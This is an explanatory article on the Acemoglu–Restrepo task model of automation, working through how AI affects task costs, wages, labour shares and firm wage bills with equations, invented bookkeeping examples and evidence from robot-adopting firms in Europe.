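# Does AI Lower Firms' Labour Costs? The Acemoglu–Restrepo Model of Task Automation and the Evidence

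## What is a routine task, and what counts as a saving in labour costs?

The task model of automation is a way of analysing how machines and software change a firm's costs and demand for labour. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it in a series of papers from 2018 onwards. In their model, making any product requires a set of tasks, and a firm assigns each task to labour or capital, whichever costs less. Capital means machines and software, including artificial intelligence (AI). Automation means using capital for a task that people used to do.

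Whether AI lowers a firm's labour costs can depend on whether "labour costs" means the pay that goes into one piece of work, the total the firm pays its staff, or the share of its income that goes to them. These do not always rise and fall together. Firms also hire and pay people for jobs, while AI takes over tasks within those jobs.

### A job is a bundle of tasks

A task is a unit of work that goes into making a product. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) gives the example of a car. People or machines have to design it, obtain the parts, assemble them, weld them and so on. A job is a set of tasks that one person does for one wage.

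Even a clerical job can include many tasks. The entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* in O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 28. The clerk matches order forms with invoices, calculates interest charges, codes documents by company procedure and processes the payroll. The same clerk also answers the telephone, handles questions about particular accounts and reports discrepancies between records. The United States had about 1.6 million of these clerks in 2024, and their median pay in 2025 was $24.36 an hour.

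The clerk's wage of $24.36 an hour pays for all of the clerk's tasks. If software takes over only the matching of invoices, at almost no cost, the firm still pays the clerk the same hourly wage. It saves nothing on labour until a manager cuts the clerk's hours, leaves a vacancy open or finds the clerk other work worth paying for.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that this picture is becoming outdated. They say economists have assumed that automation replaces tasks one at a time and leaves the rest of the occupation in place. An AI agent, meaning a system that works towards a goal through many steps and selects its own tools, can do the whole sequence. In their bookkeeping example, if agents could close the monthly books at 80% of human quality, and one reviewer could catch the remaining errors across fifty agents, a firm would have little reason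 to keep its bookkeepers for the leftover fifth of the work. Those figures are hypothetical, and the displacement scores in the rest of the paper are projections from assumed adoption curves. Still, they seem right that agents could take over a bundle of tasks together. This may not need a new theory, because deciding what to do next and passing work from one step to another are also tasks, even if few job descriptions list them.

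### Routine tasks follow rules that a programmer can write down

Economists use "routine" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it means repetitive or dull. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. A programmer must be able to state in advance what the machine will do in every contingency. Their earliest example of such a machine is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards.

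Calculating interest and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line are both routine in this sense. Reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque is not, because nobody can write down the rules by which people recognise a badly made 7. Driving through city traffic was another of Autor and colleagues' examples of a non-routine task. They explain such cases by quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it is routine, since any literate adult can read a cheque and a bank clerk may do it hundreds of times a day.

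Autor and colleagues also divide tasks into manual work and work with information. Record-keeping and calculation are routine information work, while medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing are non-routine. Among manual tasks, sorting and repetitive assembly are routine, but cleaning buildings and driving trucks are not. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks, make people more productive in non-routine information work, and have little effect on non-routine manual work.

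US data from 1960 to 1998 broadly support these predictions. The researchers scored jobs using the task ratings in a government handbook, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, on a scale that puts the average job of 1960 at 50. By 1998 the score for routine information work had fallen to 44, and the score for non-routine work with other people had risen to 62. The shift was small in the 1960s and sped up in each later decade. For the 1990s, their fitted line shows almost no decline in routine information work in an industry where computer use did not grow, although individual industries vary widely around that line. This is a correlation, but the timing makes it more persuasive than most correlations.

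Whether a task is routine also depends on how firms arrange the work. A factory that controls lighting, position and parts closely enough can automate a job that would otherwise require flexible vision and movement. A machine need not do everything a worker does. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work, though they could not verify signatures or make polite conversation.

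### Machine learning and the tasks that are easy to learn

Autor and colleagues were writing about the computers of their day. In a footnote, they mention neural networks, software that recognises patterns, as a technology under development that had so far played little part. Machine learning has since removed the need for anyone to state the rules. To build a network that reads cheques, an engineer collects many images of handwritten amounts, each labelled with the correct figure, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors. The finished network can recognise a handwritten 7 even though its makers still could not write down how to do so.

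In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) proposes a new rule of thumb that trained software easily automates what people can verify, whereas hand-written software easily automates what they can specify, such as typing and bookkeeping in the 1980s. Training goes well when the system can start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each. He thinks creative and strategic work lags, along with work that combines real-world knowledge, context and common sense. This is a practitioner's judgement, offered without measurements, but it does explain why "routine" no longer marks the limit of what machines can do. Reading handwriting, for example, is still non-routine by the 2003 definition, although machines can now do it.

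Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, draws a similar line between tasks that are easy for an AI system to learn and tasks that are hard. A task is easy to learn if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link from action to result. It is hard to learn if the right action depends on many features of the situation and there is no objective measure of success to learn from.

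This distinction divides tasks differently from the older one, as a bookkeeper's work shows. Matching an order form with its invoice is routine and easy to learn. Reading a handwritten receipt is non-routine but also easy to learn, because the amount is either right or wrong. Deciding how hard to press an old customer who has stopped paying is non-routine and hard to learn, because the answer depends on the customer's troubles, the firm's own need for cash and the history between them, and because nobody finds out what would have happened if the firm had sent a softer letter.

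Some routine tasks are hard to learn, though these are rarer. For example, many firms treat a fixed percentage of overdue bills as probably uncollectible. A programmer can write that rule in one line, but the firm finds out only months later, if at all, whether the percentage was a good one, and the result also reflects everything else that happened to the customers. These tasks matter least in practice, because a firm that already has the rule does not need to train a model.

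Karpathy's test and Acemoglu's both require a measure of success, but Acemoglu's also requires a simple link between action and result. Mathematics and programming often lack that simple link. The route from a single step to a finished proof, for example, is complex. Yet Karpathy lists both fields among those where AI progresses fastest, possibly beyond the top experts. This suggests that the measure of success matters more than the simplicity of the link, at least where a machine can practise easily.

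Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, sort tasks into simple and complex by four features: how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how far they depend on other tasks and how much context they need. They class a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of these. More than 70% of the experiments in their review tested simple tasks, so most of the evidence on AI at work comes from the kind of task AI should do best.

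### Four measures of labour cost

The following example uses invented figures to show how a cheaper task relates to a cheaper product, a smaller wage bill and a smaller labour share. A bookkeeping firm sells sets of accounts, each covering one month for one client. For each set, a clerk paid $25 an hour spends two hours on posting (matching and entering invoices) and two hours on client work (checking, answering questions and chasing missing receipts). Equipment and ordinary software add $25 to the cost of each task, so a set costs $150, of which $100 is labour. The firm sells 1,000 sets a month at cost, owns its equipment and buys in nothing else.

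The firm can use AI in two ways. With task complementarity, AI makes workers more productive in a task they still do. Here, it helps the clerk finish posting in 72 minutes, at a labour cost of $30. The labour-cost saving, which is the proportional fall in the labour cost of the task, is 40%. Labour made up two thirds of the cost of posting, so the overall cost saving on the task is 40% times two thirds, or 27%, before counting the price of the AI. With automation, AI takes over posting altogether, at $35 a set instead of $75.

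| | Before AI | AI helps with posting | AI takes over posting | AI takes over posting and sales grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets sold per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Labour cost of posting, per set | $50 | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of one set | $150 | $130 | $110 | $110 |
| Wage bill per month | $100,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Labour share | 67% | 62% | 45% | 45% |

The wage bill is everything the firm pays for labour in the month. The labour share is the part of value added that goes to labour, and value added is sales minus purchases from other firms. In the last column, the firm has passed its saving on to clients, and the lower price has attracted many more of them. It now pays for 4,400 hours of clerks' time a month, up from 4,000, so the wage bill has risen by 10%. But posting no longer has any labour cost, each set is 27% cheaper, and the labour share has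 fallen from 67% to 45%.

A 27% price cut is unlikely to more than double sales across a whole industry, but it might do so for a single firm that takes clients from slower rivals. According to Restrepo, most studies of individual firms find a lower labour share at firms that automate, and studies also report higher sales and employment at these firms than at their competitors. He cautions that little can be inferred from this growth about employment in the economy as a whole. Much of this research concerns industrial robots, but the caution applies equally to AI.

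The labour share can also rise without any worker gaining. If the AI's price falls from $35 a set to $15 and sales stay at 1,000, a set costs $90. The $50 that goes to clerks is then 56% of the cost instead of 45%, but the wage bill is unchanged. If the AI still costs $35 and the firm automates posting but keeps charging $150, clients save nothing, the owners keep $40 a set, and the labour share drops to 33%.

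Labour's share of value added also depends on whether the firm owns or rents its AI. The table treats the AI as the firm's own capital. If the firm rents it from a supplier, the $35 counts as a purchase, and value added per set is only $75. Labour's $50 is then 67% of value added, the same as before AI, though it is still 45% of sales. Restrepo can use sales and value added interchangeably because firms in his model buy nothing from one another. Researchers studying real firms that subscribe to AI services have to specify whether they are measuring labour's share of sales or of value added.

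### From Zeira to Acemoglu and Restrepo

Traditional growth theory largely left out these distinctions. Its standard formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), relates output Y to capital K, labour L and a technology term A. The labour share is then always 1 − α, however technology changes. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recount, this constant share became hard to reconcile with the decline in labour shares across advanced economies since the 1980s.

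In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) studied inventions that reduce the labour a producer needs but increase the capital. He found that only countries with high productivity adopt them, because a machine is worth its price only where the labour it replaces is expensive enough. This comparison between the cost of a worker and the cost of a machine is still central to the task model.

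To study which tasks machines would take over, Autor and colleagues used the production function Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour and β lies between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, routine workers can earn no more than the cost of computers that do the same amount of work. As computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls and workers move to non-routine tasks, where the cheaper routine input has made labour more productive. The model keeps the division between routine and non-routine tasks fixed and varies only the price of computers.

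In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* offered a more flexible model, in which the assignment of workers to tasks was an outcome and new technology could let machines take over tasks that labour had done before. Acemoglu and Restrepo built on this from 2018. In their model, automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand when a task passes from labour to capital, while the productivity effect raises demand in the remaining tasks as costs fall and output grows. They also included a reinstatement effect, which raises demand when new tasks appear for people to do. By 2022 they had a version with many groups of workers, each with its own share of the tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* then applied the approach to AI, estimating the gain to the whole economy from the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average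 cost saving on those tasks.

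## How does the Acemoglu–Restrepo model of automation work?

Older models of production calculate output directly from total labour and total capital, without representing individual tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, object that technology in those models can only make labour or capital more productive at what it already does. A welding robot instead lets capital do a task that only labour could do before. Most of the Acemoglu–Restrepo model's distinctive predictions come from treating automation this way.

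### From tasks to output

Number the tasks from 0 to N, and let z stand for any one of them. If y(z) is the amount of task z that workers and machines carry out, total output Y is

Y = ( ∫₀ᴺ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz )^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how readily production shifts towards tasks that become cheaper. If the price of one small task falls by 30% and σ is 0.5, firms use about 20% more of the task and spend 16% less on it. If σ is 1, they use 43% more and spend the same as before, and if σ is above 1, they spend more.

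When σ is below 1, economists call the tasks complements. For example, a bookkeeping firm that could suddenly match invoices very cheaply would gain little from matching more of them unless someone also dealt with more clients.

### Who does each task?

Labour and capital can both contribute to a task:

y(z) = A_L × γ_L(z) × l(z) + A_K × γ_K(z) × k(z)

Here l(z) is the hours people spend on task z, and k(z) is the amount of capital used in it. The terms γ_L(z) and γ_K(z) are the productivity of labour and capital in that task. If no machine can do the task, γ_K(z) is zero. The terms A_L and A_K are the productivity of labour and capital that applies across all tasks.

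The plus sign makes labour and capital perfect substitutes within a task, so a unit of the task is worth the same whichever produced it. This is a strong assumption, but Restrepo argues that it is close to the truth if one defines tasks narrowly enough. For example, software that receives and dispatches sales orders can, for all practical purposes, replace a clerk in that task.

He mentions two ways of relaxing the assumption. Some machines need people to tend them, as spinning machines did, and some customers prefer dealing with a person. Both matter for AI, since people often have to check its output. The simplest remedy is to treat checking as a separate task that labour still does.

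Because either one will do, the firm only has to compare costs. Let w be the hourly wage and R(z) the cost of renting a unit of the capital that task z requires. An hour of labour produces A_L γ_L(z) units of the task, so each unit costs w divided by that number. The cost with capital works the same way. Labour keeps the task only if

w / (A_L γ_L(z)) < R(z) / (A_K γ_K(z))

For example, a worker who earns $30 an hour and does 10 units of a task in that time costs the firm $3 a unit. An AI system that does 100 units a day for $210 lowers the cost to $2.10 a unit. If the quality is the same and the task needs nothing else, the firm saves 30% by automating. The worker would cost less than the AI system only by accepting less than $21 an hour or by doing more than about 14 units an hour.

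AI might itself help the worker to do 16 units an hour. If the software cost 10 cents a unit, each unit would cost about $1.98 in total, and the task would stay with labour. So the same advance in AI can automate a task at one firm and assist the worker at another, depending on wages and the software's cost in each use.

### The threshold between capital's tasks and labour's

The model then orders the tasks from 0 to N, starting with those in which capital has the greatest cost advantage over labour and ending with those in which labour has the greatest advantage. The costs of using capital and labour therefore cross only once, at a threshold task called I. Capital does every task up to I, and labour does every task beyond it. In bookkeeping, calculating interest would lie near 0, and deciding how hard to press a long-standing customer for payment would lie near N. AI has probably moved the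 reading of handwritten receipts from labour's side of I to capital's.

The threshold can stay where it is for either of two reasons. One is that no machine can do the next task. When a new AI system can do it, the cost of using capital for that task drops from infinity to, say, $2.10, and the firm immediately saves 30%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this automation and represent it as a rise in I.

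In other cases a machine can already do the next task but costs more than a worker. Making machines more capable then changes nothing, because firms were not using all the ability machines already had. If the machine gradually becomes cheaper, firms switch when it costs the same as a worker, so they save almost nothing on the task at first. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, show that this switch by itself adds very little to output. Most of the gain comes from tasks that capital was already doing, which have also become cheaper, and wages rise as a result. AI's effect on wages therefore depends partly on whether machines' ability or their price had kept firms from automating.

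### Four channels

AI can affect production through four channels in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and each corresponds to a change in a different symbol.

| Channel | What changes | Example | Effect on wages, with a fixed amount of capital | Effect on the labour share, with σ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | I rises | Software takes over the matching of invoices | Up or down | Down |
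| Task complementarity | γ_L(z) rises in some of labour's tasks | A clerk answers clients' questions faster with AI | Up, if σ is larger than capital's share of income | Down |
| Deepening of earlier automation | γ_K(z) rises in capital's tasks | Better payroll software replaces an older version | Up | Up |
| New tasks | N rises | Electricians begin to install fibre-optic cable | Up | Up |

Deepening also involves better machines, but it differs from automation because machines were already doing the task. Replacing old payroll software with new software, for example, takes no work from anybody. It makes the product cheaper, and firms that sell more of it need more people for the tasks that labour still does.

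New tasks are harder to picture in advance, so the best examples come from the past. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe how ethernet networks, fibre optics and heating systems that detect whether a room is occupied gave electricians work that required knowledge they had not needed before. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. In the 2018 and 2019 versions of the model, a new task replaces an obsolete one, so the total number of tasks stays the same while the number done by labour grows.

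Some of this new work brings little benefit to the people who do it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues consider these jobs closer to an expansion of existing work than to new work, because the skills were common or quick to learn and the pay was low. They also add a fifth kind of technology, which lets less expert workers do work that once required experts. It moves tasks from one group of workers to another, so it does not appear in a model with only one kind of labour. Much of what AI does at work may be of this kind.

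### How automation changes wages

To find the effect on wages, begin with the demand for labour in a single task. Set the price of final output at 1, and let p(z) be the price of task z. Firms then use Y × p(z)^(−σ) units of the task, which means that they use more of it when it is cheaper. If labour does the task, its price is the labour cost of a unit, w / (A_L γ_L(z)). Dividing the number of units by what a worker does in an hour gives the hours that firms need. Adding these up over all of labour's tasks gives the total demand for labour, and this must equal the labour available, L. Solving for the wage gives

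w = ( G × Y / L )^(1/σ)

where G is the sum of (A_L γ_L(z))^(σ−1) over the tasks from I to N. It measures the weight of the tasks that labour still does. When σ is 1, G is simply the number of those tasks.

Automation takes tasks out of G, but it also raises Y. For a small change, with L constant,

percentage change in w = (1/σ) × (percentage rise in Y − percentage fall in G)

The rise in Y is the productivity effect, and the fall in G is the displacement effect. People who have lost a task have to move to the remaining tasks, and wages must fall until firms want to employ them all. The model assumes that they all find work, so the harm takes the form of lower pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that in reality some of it would take the form of lower employment.

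Suppose σ is 1, and labour does 60% of tasks and receives 60% of income. AI then takes over 1% of all tasks, cutting the cost of each by 30%. This saves 0.3% of total costs, and firms gain a little more by using the cheaper tasks more heavily, so output rises by about 0.36%. But labour loses one in sixty of its tasks, or 1.67%. The rise in output offsets only part of this loss, so wages fall by about 1.3%.

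With these numbers, AI would have to be 81% cheaper than a worker, not just 30%, for the productivity effect to make up for the displacement. *Modeling Automation* contains a similar example, in which σ is 0.7 and people and machines are equally productive in every task. At the US ratio of capital to annual output, about 3, displacement again outweighs the productivity effect and automation lowers wages.

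The size of the saving still matters, because displacement is the same whether AI is slightly or much cheaper than a worker. Automation that barely saves money is therefore the worst kind for wages. This also means the same technology can have different effects in different places. The AI system that does a unit for $2.10 saves 30% where workers earn $30 an hour, but less than 5% where they earn $22. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may explain why automation seems to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

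### Why the supply of capital decides the sign

These examples hold the amount of capital fixed, so the capital used for AI has to come from tasks that machines already do. This raises the rental price of capital, and its owners receive much of the gain. With capital fixed, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) find in *The Race between Man and Machine* that automation reduces employment and may reduce wages. Their full model lets capital accumulate.

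Suppose instead that firms can rent as much capital as they like at an unchanged price. Automation makes the product cheaper to produce, so firms expand and compete for the same workers. They bid up wages until the product again costs as much to make as it sells for. In the example where workers do 60% of the tasks, the cost saving is 0.36%. Labour accounts for 60% of costs, so a wage rise of 0.6% uses up the saving. Only the supply of capital differs from the earlier case, in which the same AI system lowered wages by 1.3%.

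Output also grows much more, by about 2.3% instead of 0.36%. Most of this growth comes from firms adding nearly 5% to the stock of capital because there are now more uses for it, rather than from AI being cheaper than people.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) find the same reversal in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, a study of public finances in the European Union. In their main scenario, capital takes over an extra 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services, which initially cuts the cost of each of these tasks by 20%. If capital is available at a fixed world price, output grows by 12% and wages rise, but if the stock of capital is fixed, wages fall. Saving 20% on 5% of tasks reduces costs by only 1%, so here too most of the growth must come from additional capital.

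Assuming a fixed capital stock suits the short run, when nobody can build many new machines. A fixed rental price is more reasonable over many years, or for a small country that can attract capital from abroad. The world as a whole cannot import capital, so if every country automates at once, the price of capital could stay high for some time. The optimistic result therefore seems more reliable for one small country than for all countries together, at least in the early years.

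### Why helping workers may barely raise their pay

It seems natural that a tool that makes people more productive should raise their wages in proportion. With little scope for substitution between tasks, this need not happen. If AI makes labour more productive in all of its tasks and the amount of capital stays fixed, the formula in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Modeling Automation* becomes

percentage change in w = (1 − s_K/σ) × percentage change in labour's productivity

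where s_K is capital's share of income. With s_K at 0.4 and σ at 0.5, the first term is only 0.2. Workers who produce 10% more earn 2% more. If AI helps them in only a quarter of their work, they earn 0.5% more.

This is because buyers need the output of labour's tasks and of capital's tasks together. When workers produce more and machines produce the same as before, labour's output becomes relatively plentiful and its price falls. In the example, each unit a worker produces loses about 8% of its value, which offsets most of the gain. If σ were below 0.4, wages would fall.

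If capital becomes 10% more productive in the tasks it already does, wages rise by s_K/σ times 10%, or 8%. Workers would gain four times as much from a given improvement in existing machines as from an equal improvement in their own productivity. For example, if a firm's payroll software is always slow, speeding up the software would raise the value of a clerk's time more than having the clerk work faster.

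These results depend on σ and on the supply of capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo place most estimates of σ between 0.5 and 1, so 0.5 is at the pessimistic end. At 0.8, the figure they use for US industries, a 10% rise in labour's productivity raises wages by 5%. If firms can rent any amount of capital at a fixed price, wages rise by the full 10% whatever σ is. Task complementarity may therefore do little to raise pay in the short run, but nothing in the model suggests that this would last once the stock of capital has adjusted.

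### Why automation always lowers the labour share

Wages can go either way, but the labour share cannot. The wage bill equals value added multiplied by the labour share, so automation enlarges the pie and gives labour a smaller slice. The formula for the slice is

s_L = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ( (A_L/w) × (R/A_K) )^(1−σ) )

Acemoglu and Restrepo call Γ the task content of production. It measures the share of tasks that labour does, adjusted for how productive labour and capital are in their tasks. The last bracket is the price of capital relative to labour, also adjusted for productivity. When σ is 1, that bracket drops out and the labour share equals Γ. One percentage point of automation then lowers the labour share from 60% to 59%, and one percentage point of new tasks raises it back to 60%. Labour can keep its share for a long time if N and I rise together.

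When tasks are complements, a second effect favours labour. Automation makes a task cheaper, but firms do not use enough extra units of it to make up for the lower price, so the task accounts for less of total spending and labour's remaining tasks account for more. Restrepo shows that this effect can soften the fall in the labour share but never reverse it. If σ is 0.5, labour makes up 60% of costs and AI is 30% cheaper than a worker, the effect offsets only about a tenth of the displacement.

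Even when AI does the work for free, which is the best case for labour's share of costs, the fall in total cost is too small to keep that share from falling. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $60 goes to labour, and AI takes over $1 of labour's work at no cost. Labour then receives $59 of $99, or 59.6%, down from 60%.

In models without tasks, whether better machines raise or lower the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. Most estimates put this elasticity below 1, which would mean that better machines raise the labour share. That makes it hard to attribute the decline in labour shares since the 1980s to better machines. In the task model, automation lowers the labour share whether the elasticity is above or below 1, so the estimates are consistent with automation having caused the decline.

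"Always" applies to the firm or industry that automates. Restrepo warns that the direction of the effect on a whole economy is harder to determine, because wages change and business moves between industries. For example, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the labour share in American agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced farm hands. But activity moved into industry, where labour received a much larger share, a shift they call the composition effect. Labour's share within industry also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as factories and offices created new jobs.

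In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) expect other forces to offset only part of AI's displacement of workers. Cost savings, extra capital and better machines may all raise the demand for labour, but output per worker still grows faster than wages. They think new tasks offset displacement the most.

### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States, 1947–2017

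Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to explain why American pay had grown slowly. They split the growth of the private sector's wage bill per head of population into four parts. The productivity effect is the growth of output per head. The composition effect comes from shifts between industries with high and low labour shares. The substitution effect is the change in each industry's labour share that movements in wages and the price of capital would cause, with σ set at 0.8. They attribute the remaining change in labour shares to a change in task content.

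Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe displacement and reinstatement directly in industry data, so they separated the two with a further assumption. They count a fall in the unexplained part of an industry's labour share over about five years as displacement, and a rise as reinstatement. If an industry both automates and creates new tasks in the same period, this method captures only the difference between the two effects, so both are probably larger than the estimates.

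| Percentage points a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

The composition and substitution effects were small in both periods. In the four decades after the Second World War, automation displaced plenty of labour, but new tasks almost exactly offset it. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, leaving a net loss of 0.35 points a year, or about 10% of labour demand over thirty years. Manufacturing did much worse, with displacement of 1.1 points a year, or about 30% over the period. The wage bill per head hardly grew after 2000.

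The main reason for the slowdown, however, was slower productivity growth rather than the shift in task content. Growth in the wage bill fell by 1.17 points between the two periods. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 points and the change in task content for 0.34. The two may be connected, since new tasks also raise productivity and there were fewer of them. But the figures are at least as consistent with disappointing productivity gains from technology as with machines displacing workers.

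Treating an unexplained remainder as displacement is risky, because the remainder includes the effects of anything else that lowers an industry's labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that employers' growing power over pay, or higher mark-ups on prices, could distort the results. Offshoring also shifts tasks away from domestic workers. Their main defence is that the remainder varies across industries as their model predicts. It is more negative in industries that installed more robots or began with more routine jobs, even after allowing for offshoring. It is more positive in industries with many new job titles or newly emerging tasks.

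Acemoglu and Restrepo also tried to explain the labour shares without any change in task content, using only improvements in the productivity of labour and capital. This would have required improvements several times larger than total US productivity growth over seven decades. The result is good evidence that something besides the productivity of labour and capital changed, but weaker evidence that automation was the only other change.

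*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) compares groups of workers instead of industries. It divides the US workforce into 500 groups by characteristics such as age, gender and race, and estimates how many of each group's tasks automation took between 1980 and 2016. For a group that lost 10% of its tasks, wages fell by 12% and hours of work per adult by 8.2% relative to other groups, which implies that its total earnings fell by roughly a fifth relative to theirs. For a group that gained 10% in new tasks, relative wages rose by 8.5% and hours by 26%.

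Automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between the groups. These comparisons cannot show whether automation made workers as a whole better or worse off, because a productivity gain that raised everybody's wages equally would leave the differences unchanged. They do show that displacement falls on the people who did the automated tasks, even when the average wage is rising. Both studies end before generative AI came into use, so they measure the effects of robots and older software.

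## When tasks become cheaper, does a firm's wage bill fall?

Most firms are too small to affect wages or the price of capital, so they take both as given. A firm's wage bill then depends on how much labour goes into each unit of its product and how many units it sells. Automation reduces the labour in each unit, but a lower product price can raise sales enough to increase the wage bill, as it did for the bookkeeping firm whose sales more than doubled.

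### How much do sales have to grow?

Suppose a product costs $100 to make, of which $60 goes to labour. The firm uses AI costing $7 to automate tasks that cost it $10 in labour. It needs its tasks in fixed proportions (σ is zero), and it passes the whole saving on to customers.

The product now costs $97, 3% less than before, and $50 of that is labour. If output stays the same, the wage bill falls by a sixth. The firm has to sell 20% more to bring the wage bill back to its old level.

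Whether a 3% price cut can achieve this depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. Here ε must satisfy (1/0.97)^ε = 1.2, so it must be about 6. If the AI costs $1 instead of $7, the product costs $91, and an elasticity of about 1.9 is enough.

The table shows what the firm pays for labour after automating, for every $60 it paid before.

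| Cost of the AI | Cost of the product | Sales unchanged | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $97 | $50 | $52 | $53 | $56 | $60 |
| $4 | $94 | $50 | $53 | $57 | $64 | $72 |
| $1 | $91 | $50 | $55 | $60 | $73 | $88 |

A small saving is therefore more likely to cut the wage bill than a large one. In every row, the AI reduces the labour in each unit from $60 to $50, but only a large saving lowers the price enough to bring in many new customers. The firm is still better off with the cheaper AI, because any extra wages pay for extra output that it can sell.

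Restrepo derives the general version for small changes:

percentage change in revenue = (ε − 1) × c

percentage change in employment = (ε − σ) × c − d

c is the percentage fall in unit cost, and d is the percentage of the firm's labour that automation displaces. Both equations compare a firm that automates with a similar firm that does not. With wages held fixed, the wage bill changes by the same percentage as employment.

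Displacement appears only in the second equation, so a firm's revenue can grow while its wage bill shrinks. With the $7 AI and an elasticity of 4, for example, revenue rises by about 10% and the wage bill falls by 6%. Rapid growth at a firm that automates therefore does not prove that it is spending more on labour.

With fixed proportions, the equations imply that the wage bill recovers if ε is at least roughly 1 divided by the product of labour's share of costs and the proportional saving on the automated tasks. For the $7 AI that is 1/(0.6 × 0.3), or 5.6, close to the exact answer of 6. If labour made up 80% of the firm's costs, an elasticity of just over 4 would be enough, because the same $10 would be a smaller part of its wage bill. If proportions can vary, with σ at 0.5, the required elasticity is still about 6, because the firm's costs fall slightly further but it also uses slightly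 less labour per unit.

The assumption about prices matters much more. A firm that keeps half of the $3 saving as profit cuts its price by only 1.5%, so it would need an elasticity of about 12. If it keeps the whole saving, it gains no new customers and its wage bill stays at $50.

### One firm or a whole industry?

Economists often assume an elasticity of about 4 for a single manufacturer. Humlum's (2021) study of Danish firms, *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, takes this value from earlier research. At that elasticity, the AI in the example would have to be about 45% cheaper than the workers for the wage bill to recover.

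Demand for a whole industry's output responds less to price, because a firm cannot take customers from rivals that have also cut their prices. Restrepo notes that an industry's elasticity of demand can even be below 1. If it is exactly 1, customers spend the same total as before, and labour receives a smaller share. Even if AI were free, the wage bill would then recover only to $56.

The first firm to automate may therefore take on staff, while the industry as a whole pays less for labour once rivals have automated too. In the model in *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020), a firm that automates hires more people even though total employment falls if the cost saving from automation lies between two thresholds. The lower threshold depends on how readily customers switch between firms, and the upper one on how readily the supply of capital grows.

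For example, suppose labour receives 60% of income, the elasticity of demand for each firm is 4, and a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 1%. A firm that automates then employs more people, relative to its rivals, if the machine is at least 43% cheaper than a worker. Total employment falls unless the machine is at least 57% cheaper. If the saving is between 43% and 57%, a survey of the firms that automated would find them hiring even though total employment was falling.

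### Firms that bought robots

The best evidence from before AI comes from industrial robots, because customs and tax records show which firms bought them. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 with about 55,000 that did not, controlling for each firm's industry, location, and initial size and productivity. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) made a similar comparison in Spain, and *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) did so in the Netherlands. All three studies found that firms with robots grew faster than comparable firms and employed more people, but that labour received a smaller share.

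| | Output or value added | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2010–2015 | +20% | +11% | −4.3 points |
| Spain, within four years | +20–25% | +10% | −5 to −7 points |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | +15% | +4% | −5 points |

In France, hourly pay at these firms also rose by about 1%, so their wage bills grew by roughly 12% relative to other firms. When the researchers gave more weight to firms with more employees, hourly pay no longer rose and the wage bill grew by about 5%.

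Humlum measured wage bills directly. He matched 454 Danish firms that bought robots with firms in the same industry that had similar sales and spent a similar share of their wages on line workers. After buying robots, firms sold 20% more. They paid 20% less to production workers such as welders and assemblers, but their total wage bill rose by 8% because they hired engineers, researchers and skilled technicians.

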